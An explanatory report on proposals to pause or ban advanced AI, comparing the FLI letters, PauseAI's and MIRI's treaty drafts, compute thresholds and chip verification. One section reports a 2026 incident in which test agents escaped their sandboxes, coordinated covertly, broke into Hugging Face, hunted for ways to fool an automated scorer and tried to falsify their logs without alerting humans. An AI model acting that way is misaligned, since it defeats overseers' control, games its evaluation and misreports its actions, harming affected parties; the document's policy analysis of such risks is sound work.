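# Moratorium proposals on advanced AI: what they demand, what would end them, and which tactics their advocates accept or reject

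## What a moratorium on advanced AI means and how the idea spread

A moratorium on advanced AI, or pause, is a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems that lasts until a set date or until some condition is met. The idea became widely known through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked every AI company to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months, but none did. Since then, scientists and campaign groups have called for longer halts and outright bans, and Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced bills for bans and freezes in the US Congress. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, publicly supported slower progress.

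### Terms

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), OpenAI, Meta and regulators have typically used the phrase to separate the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that marked the frontier in March 2023, is now far behind it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but several leading companies say they intend to build it.

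Developers train a model by running it over huge amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers who want a threshold usually base it on compute, because a company knows how much it plans to use before training starts, while nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so models below a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

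Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that when alignment fails, the fault may stay hidden until the system has more autonomy or capability, so a good test result today is limited evidence that a later model will be aligned. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which speeds up progress. This has already begun in part; in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase. Recursive self-improvement makes misalignment more worrying because a misaligned system that designs its successor may pass on the fault faster than people can find it.

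### Pause, ban and pacing

Much of the disagreement over moratoria arises because people use the word "pause" loosely. The simplest kind of pause has an end date, like the one the 2023 letter proposed. A conditional ban instead keeps a kind of AI illegal until someone shows that stated conditions hold.

In practice, a pause and a ban can come to the same thing. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said in September 2023 that companies had to stop making models more powerful until the models could meet agreed safety standards, as The Decoder reported. Tegmark called this a pause, but a lawyer might well call it a conditional ban. The name matters less than who has to act for the situation to change. Training restarts after a fixed-term halt unless someone extends it, whereas a conditional halt continues until someone makes the case for restarting.

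At least one critic of moratoria has said he would object less to a permanent ban, which has no exit, than to a conditional one. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* records an exchange about FLI's 2025 call for a conditional ban, in which the policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply said "never". He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he could not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had thought the condition was a concession to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have stayed silent, but Ball's objection does raise the practical difficulty that a safety condition is worth little unless the ban allows the research needed to satisfy it.

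Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in The Indian Express). It means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outside evaluators confirm this. A company that paces itself may still stop temporarily. OpenAI halted training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic has postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). These are short, voluntary stops by single firms, and moratorium campaigners want much more. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the whole family of measures,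 meaning the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

### What stops, who enforces it, what ends it

A workable proposal has to settle what stops, who enforces the halt, and what ends it. If it is vague about what stops, nobody can tell a violation from ordinary work. Without an enforcer, each company has a reason to carry on in case its rivals do. The experts in Nolan's account think no single company can credibly slow down alone, since it would lose ground to less cautious competitors. A halt with no stated condition for ending may lapse before anything has changed, or continue long after the reason for it has gone.

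A proposal from October 2026 is fairly detailed. More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere want to stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years, so the moratorium would essentially end on a set date. Two of them explained the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Chipmakers would stop producing chips capable of such training and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training needs. People could keep using the AI they have, and the limits built into the chips would enforce most of the ban. The researchers think this is feasible because a few near-monopolists dominate the chip supply chain, though governments would still have to impose the rule on them.

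Tegmark thinks a call for a halt need not contain all this from the start. In the exchange that Mowshowitz records, he points out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Both points seem right, but they apply to different documents. A public statement can show that many people want something without including a plan for getting it, whereas a statute or treaty needs a plan because courts and inspectors have to apply it.

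### The open letter of March 2023

FLI published its letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its central demand was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Ordinary AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue.

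"More powerful than GPT-4" was not a measurable threshold, and critics attacked it. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could cover training runs above some amount of compute, though it did not name a figure. It chose compute because most researchers thought it a good proxy for power.

The letter is less clear about when training could resume. Its headline calls for a pause of at least six months, but its body says developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, with greater confidence required for systems with larger potential effects. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable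 doubt". The letter does not say what should happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. FLI's staff conceded in the FAQ that the governance measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped a pause would help build the political will for them. Read strictly, the letter combined a short pause with the beginnings of a conditional ban, but most of the public argument was about the pause.

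FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known scientists. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari also signed. Within about ten days FLI counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Some early names were false because the text leaked before FLI was ready to check them. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. According to The Indian Express, Amodei has since explained that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

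Six months after the letter, the labs were still training models, but governments had begun to act. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. Britain was also preparing the first international summit on AI safety. Axios credited the letter with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and GPT-4 would have alarmed many people anyway. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was blunter than the institute, pointing out that no new laws had passed.

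The letter also hurt its own side. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote it had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger of extinction seriously, was glad about the letter in 2023. He now thinks that was a mistake, because opponents have spent years using the letter to mock anyone who raises the risks of future systems, including the many who didn't want a pause then.

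### From six months to a ban on superintelligence

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement contained no specific demands. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

By 2025 FLI had changed its demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and strong public support. This is narrower than the 2023 letter's demand because it doesn't cover the next ordinary model, but it could last much longer because it has no expiry date. Mowshowitz notes that critics who believe superintelligence is many years away should, on their own view, expect any reasonable version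 of the ban to barely affect AI development in the near term.

### The Hugging Face incident and the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It kept each agent in a separate sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access and no way to communicate.

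The isolation failed when the agents turned an internal server for software packages into a message board and exploited flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure to reach the internet, according to the company's technical account, as reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, and that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according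 to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*.

By 10 July one agent had found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and passed them to the others. Over the next three days agents ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production dataset workers, took full control of at least one production node and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counts more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion by itself. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

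According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, outside investigators found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check that they had solved their test honestly, but it never read them. The first reports said the agents were stealing the answers, which they could already work out themselves. Agents also tried repeatedly to falsify the logs of what they had done, mostly without success. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered whether to alert a human, but none did.

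OpenAI stressed that the test conditions did not match its normal products and that no customer data was affected, though it too called the episode a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that it felt more than half of the way to a full AI takeover. Her impression rests on a guess about how the next few generations of models will behave. The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applied only to products on the market would not have covered it. Anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide whether it also covers training and internal use.

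One week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. By mid-September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Hassabis and Musk. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown*, a professor of computing in Singapore explained the change by saying that the argument had been "almost entirely speculative" in 2023, but that there were now incidents to point to.

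### The main groups

Six organisations come up repeatedly in the debate. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes four of them: PauseAI, its American branch, Stop AI and ControlAI.

- The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is the nonprofit behind both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. Tegmark is its president and Anthony Aguirre its executive director.
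- PauseAI is an international network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, and it describes itself as being against unsafe AI development, not against AI.
- PauseAI US is the American group, under Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. It keeps to lawful protest and does not work with Stop AI.
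- Stop AI dates from 2024. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, set it up, on PauseAI's account, because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. It is best known for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of alignment and now argues for an international halt.
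- ControlAI, set up in 2023, grew out of Conjecture, an AI company that Connor Leahy ran. It holds no demonstrations and works on legislators directly, most visibly by getting members of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk.

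## A worldwide halt now: the PauseAI and MIRI proposals

PauseAI and MIRI want governments to stop work on more capable general AI everywhere now, without waiting for a clearer sign of danger. PauseAI's proposal is a short campaign document that lists what a treaty should contain. MIRI has drafted a full treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The two groups differ over where the limits should lie and who should control them, but they argue for a halt for much the same reasons.

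### Why at once and everywhere

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists, nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous. If a government sets the limit on training runs too low, people go without some useful AI until it raises the limit, but if it sets the limit too high, someone may build a system that humans cannot get back under control. Scher and colleagues think the second mistake is so much worse that governments should choose a low limit and impose it before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

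A halt is also easier to police if it starts early. As long as no existing model is dangerous, inspectors only have to look for new training. Once someone has trained a model that can do serious harm just by running, or that can do much of the work of AI research, governments also have to control its use, which takes far more intrusive monitoring. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of advancing superintelligence in this way. That judgment is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code, though writing code is only part of research. By the reasoning of Scher and colleagues, a halt that began today might need controls on running models, which their draft leaves largely undeveloped. MIRI has since warned that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, in which case nobody could count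 on being able to switch off a rogue one.

Scher and colleagues also regard alignment as unsolved. Training, rather than line-by-line programming, produces a model's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or trillions of internal numbers. Nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. The researchers point out that developers have not yet solved much easier problems. Users can still get models to produce output that the companies try to block, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people would not get a second try.

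Some people inside the companies agree that the problem is unsolved. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of caring more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded that the company does not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Coxon suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving capabilities. Hubinger's admission is good evidence that nobody has solved the problem, but it doesn't show whether researchers could solve it while development continues.

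Some people hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, so that a short pause, or none, would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work for developers much more cautious than today's, but they would not rely on it. Early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more likely to be misaligned already. Researchers would also need to align those early systems first or find a way to get honest work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of having done either.

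MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, but readers can be less pessimistic and still accept its case for the agreement. MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in the nuclear industry. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, whereas nuclear regulators can draw on decades of operating experience. Still, a reader who accepts even a fraction of the 10% has to explain why AI should face a looser standard than nuclear power.

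Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must be worldwide because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Both estimates are based on how far other countries' models lagged behind the leaders in 2025, and Scher and colleagues admit they don't know how far the leaders are from superintelligence. They kept the six-month figure in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

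Waiting would make all this harder. AI chips spread to more places each year. The authors doubt that secret data centres exist on a large scale yet, but governments may build them if they come to see AI as strategically decisive. The authors also want a halt that can last for decades. They say five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows whether that would be enough, and leaders can end a long halt early if they decide it has achieved its purpose.

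### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI (2025) calls for a temporary pause, to last until people have learned to make the most capable models safe and to "keep them under democratic control". Its proposed treaty would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Developers would need the agency's approval for every new training run above a fairly modest size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Developers would also need approval to release a finished model, after independent testers had looked for dangerous capabilities.

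A stricter rule applies to general models that pass any one of three limits: 10¹² parameters, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or an expected score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety. Narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images, would be exempt. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it says nobody should ever be allowed to train these models. Even a safe superintelligence would have to be under strong democratic control, because PauseAI considers it too powerful for any single company or country.

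Most of this was already in the October 2024 text, but PauseAI (2024) wanted to stop the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4. The 86% figure replaced that comparison. GPT-4 scored close to 86% on the exam when OpenAI released it, so the limit stayed roughly where it was but became something a regulator could measure. The exam limit would also cover an efficiently trained model that stays under 10²⁵ FLOP. Its drawback is that someone has to predict the score before training begins. That is probably easier than predicting whether a model will be dangerous, but a developer who wants permission has a strong incentive to predict a score just below the limit.

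PauseAI also changed its mind about how to get a treaty. In 2024 it sought one through the international AI safety summits, which had begun in Britain the year before, and wanted every member of the United Nations to sign. By February 2025 there had been three summits and no binding result, so PauseAI called for a new treaty-making process that would be fast, include the US and China, win the support of all countries, and allow no country a veto. These requirements seem hard to reconcile, because if a treaty can't work without the US and China, either of them can block it by staying away.

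By April 2026 PauseAI had named the agency the AI Safety Agency and explained in more detail what democratic control would mean. Under the proposal, a large enough coalition of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system even after it had been shown to be safe (PauseAI, 2026). The coalition could object to details of the release, such as the system's instructions or the values built into it. Ending the pause would thus depend on a political condition as well as a technical one, and countries could in principle refuse to let it end because they disliked whose values the system would serve.

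PauseAI says the pause must eventually be global, but it urges individual countries to begin at once without waiting for a treaty. It especially wants the US to act, or even California alone, since nearly all the leading companies are there. It also proposes two domestic laws to slow development, one banning training on copyrighted material and the other making developers liable for crimes committed with their systems. In a 2026 statement of its aims, PauseAI still says a binding international treaty should ultimately keep the pause in place.

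### MIRI's agreement between the US and China

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by an Executive Council, at first only the US and China, which would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body, under a director-general appointed by the council, would track chips, review training runs and update the technical rules. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries would join later, and the council could admit new members.

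MIRI's earlier attempt, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Its structure was more conventional, with a central International Superintelligence Agency and a council of fifteen countries that mostly decided by majority vote. The later version hands most of the checking to the American and Chinese governments and their intelligence services. Both governments would probably accept this more readily, because neither could be outvoted. It is also almost the opposite of what PauseAI wants, which is a process that no single country can veto.

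A member that suspects cheating can request a short-notice inspection, and the host country must give access within 24 hours if the council approves. But approval requires consensus, so the US or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each government would still have its satellites, spies and informants. It is uncertain whether that would be enough to make rival states comply.

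The central prohibition covers developing or deploying superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition to a model that does not exist yet. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Those limits depend on compute:

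- Below 10²² FLOP, developers can train without telling anyone.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to report the run in advance and hand over the code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must each approve it in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.
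- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for things like safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Companies have published the weights of many large models, so anyone can download and run them, and no treaty could reverse that. The lower limit is meant to stop people from improving these models much. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) leaves all these thresholds unchanged.

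### Three models against the limits

A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. Some models use only part of themselves on each token, and for those the formula counts only the parameters in use. Here are three invented models of plausible sizes:

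| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MIRI's draft | PauseAI's 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 500 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | Free to train | Needs the agency's approval |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs the agency's approval |
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal | Needs approval, plus guaranteed safety if likely to pass 86% on MMLU |

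PauseAI's proposal is stricter for the smallest models if its agency adopts the suggested floor of 1 billion parameters, but MIRI's is stricter for the largest because its compute ceiling is ten times lower. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, which places both over MIRI's limit and under PauseAI's compute limit. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, while MIRI counts about 30 above 10²⁵, of which GPT-4 was the first. MIRI is asking companies to return to training runs smaller than those they did years ago, whereas PauseAI's compute limit would freeze them at about the scale of GPT-4.

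### Finding and watching the chips

MIRI would verify compute limits by tracking hardware. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies and well-funded university laboratories but hardly any private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and continue using them remotely for permitted work.

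The limit of 16 follows from how long a forbidden training run would take. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an efficient training run in practice uses about half that capacity, so sixteen provide 8 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, an undeclared but legal cluster could pass the reporting threshold of 10²² operations in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching the prohibited level of 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, or about four years.

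Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed above. Switching to 8-bit numbers would not get around the limits, because the draft counts 8-bit operations in full.

Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. The authors think finding a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 is probably not too hard. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By the same arithmetic, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months, and 1,000 would reach it in a little over three weeks. A thousand H100s would have cost about $30 million in 2025, which any government and many companies could afford. The authors don't think one prohibited run would be a disaster, because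 they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. The same thousand chips would need almost eight months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives investigators and whistleblowers more time to notice.

To stop new hidden clusters from forming, the technical body would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Few companies make the chips, which makes them easier to track. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would need special permission to buy the chips, which would give them a reason to join.

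Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Operators might also have to connect the chips with slow cables, since training with 2025's methods moves far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If the technical body decided it could not verify what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch its chips off. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the plan, Scher (2025) acknowledged that telling harmless AI activity from dangerous activity is one of the main difficulties. Remote checks built into the chips would help a good deal, but the authors think reliable ones would probably take another two to five years to develop.

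### Better algorithms and the limits on research

Better algorithms would quickly weaken these compute limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen undeclared chips could then train it in two weeks. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on clusters, but to keep it equally effective they would have to cut it from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They would soon have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

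The erosion has already begun. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much compute as the agreement would allow. The same trend implies that, more than a year after the draft appeared, a developer could train an equally able model at roughly the legal limit. The authors expected this and set the ceiling below the level they thought dangerous, partly to leave a margin for it. That margin shrinks every year that governments put off signing. Progress can also come in jumps. The authors attribute a 7.2-fold saving to a single invention, the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models.

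For this reason the agreement would restrict research as well as training, which the authors call controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover four areas:

- methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training over many scattered computers, or of getting around the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
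- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to forbid. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the forbidden research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

Enforcing this would require monitoring researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that do closely related research. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to frontier models. A large secret project would therefore be hard to staff. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could still pursue an entirely different approach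 to AI, and that the agreement might not survive if it worked. PauseAI shares their concern about cheaper training and would also limit hardware improvements and the publication of new algorithms, although it presents these limits as long-term policies to consider, not as part of the treaty.

### How the agreement would begin

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once, so they describe one way governments might work up to it. The American and Chinese leaders would begin by pledging not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Each country would start tracking its own chips. Later they would set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking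 them before the full agreement took effect. That agreement would also recognise a right to disrupt violators, by force as a last resort.

This is hard to reconcile with the demand to stop now. The commentary on *A Tentative Draft* advises governments against taking smaller steps first, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The later paper accepts smaller steps because there is no political will for larger ones. It presents the sequence as an illustration and gives no timetable, but the talks that led to the first START treaty on nuclear weapons took nine years, which gives some idea of the pace. MIRI hopes that a crisis, a near miss or strong public pressure would speed up the process.

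### What would end it

The agreement's exit clause is in the authors' explanation of their plan, and not in the fifteen articles. There Scher and colleagues write that the agreement should persist "until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous". They leave the details open to debate, but say that the conditions for lifting restrictions "may include" the following:

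- a strong field of alignment research, with "a years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems"
- what they call "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods"
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project to develop AI, which "proceeds with due caution"

World leaders might also require progress on unemployment, the concentration of power, geopolitical instability and misuse before lifting any restrictions. The authors do not specify how many years of success would be enough, or whose consensus would count. It is also unclear whether anyone could apply these conditions in practice.

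The articles themselves contain no condition for ending the halt. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but changing the articles requires the consensus of the Executive Council, and either the US or China could veto a looser threshold. If one of the two decided that alignment was solved and the other did not, the halt would continue. The proposal presents this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure. But a government could also keep the halt in place for reasons unrelated to safety, for instance because it expected to lose the race that would follow.

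A country could leave on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, a formula the authors borrowed from the treaty banning chemical weapons. But it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The authors know of no earlier treaty with such demanding withdrawal terms. They also recognise that a halt might fail before its conditions were met. Leaders who suspected a secret project somewhere might have to choose between living with that risk and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves.

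### The costs that MIRI concedes

Scher and colleagues list several drawbacks of a halt. The world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might leak commercial or military secrets. The US would also give up its technological lead. That loss may be smaller than it sounds if the lead is only about six months, as they estimate, but American officials who think AI will decide the balance of power could still consider it too much to give up.

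The authors also admit that a government could abuse the agreement, which would concentrate AI hardware in a few places and give officials a reason to watch researchers. They reply that an uncontrolled race is worse for freedom, since an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest narrow legal powers, international control and transparency as safeguards. These safeguards would be easier to provide in the US than in China, which would have an equal say over the system.

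## Bans and freezes proposed in law and in public statements

Some advocates of a halt have appealed to the public and to national legislatures instead of drafting a treaty. FLI and ControlAI want governments to ban superintelligence. In Congress, Sanders has introduced one bill that would halt the construction of data centres and another that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the training of large models.

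### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI's one-sentence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets two conditions for lifting it. There must be "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", and the statement also requires "strong public buy-in". FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

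Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition would stay if researchers agreed that they could build superintelligence safely but the public still did not want it. FLI published a poll alongside the statement to show that most Americans do not want superintelligence yet. The statement does not specify who would judge either condition, so a government that adopted it would have to decide whose agreement counts as consensus and how to measure public buy-in.

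The signatories have little else in common. They include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field; Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, from the American right; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Pope's adviser on AI; five Nobel laureates; and Prince Harry and Meghan.

The signatories also disagree about what the statement demands. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio talked about what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which suggests he expects someone to build it eventually. But the actor Stephen Fry called it a power that people could by definition neither understand nor control, and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called building it immoral and unnecessary. On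 Fry's view the first condition can never be met, so the statement amounts to a permanent ban, while Russell's reading is closer to a licensing rule. The wording fits both readings because it leaves open whether the conditions can ever be met.

### ControlAI's case for prohibition

ControlAI supports the same demand and takes it to politicians one country at a time. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's head, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

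Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister in Britain who names ControlAI as part of the coalition, calls for a prohibition "for the foreseeable future" in his February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that companies will not stop by themselves, because each feels compelled to keep up with its competitors. Hassabis had said at Davos a few weeks earlier that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same, but Hunt sees no sign that they will. Hunt concludes that governments have to step in. He thinks even the great military powers have a reason to agree, since they could lose control of their own weapons systems as they build more AI into them.

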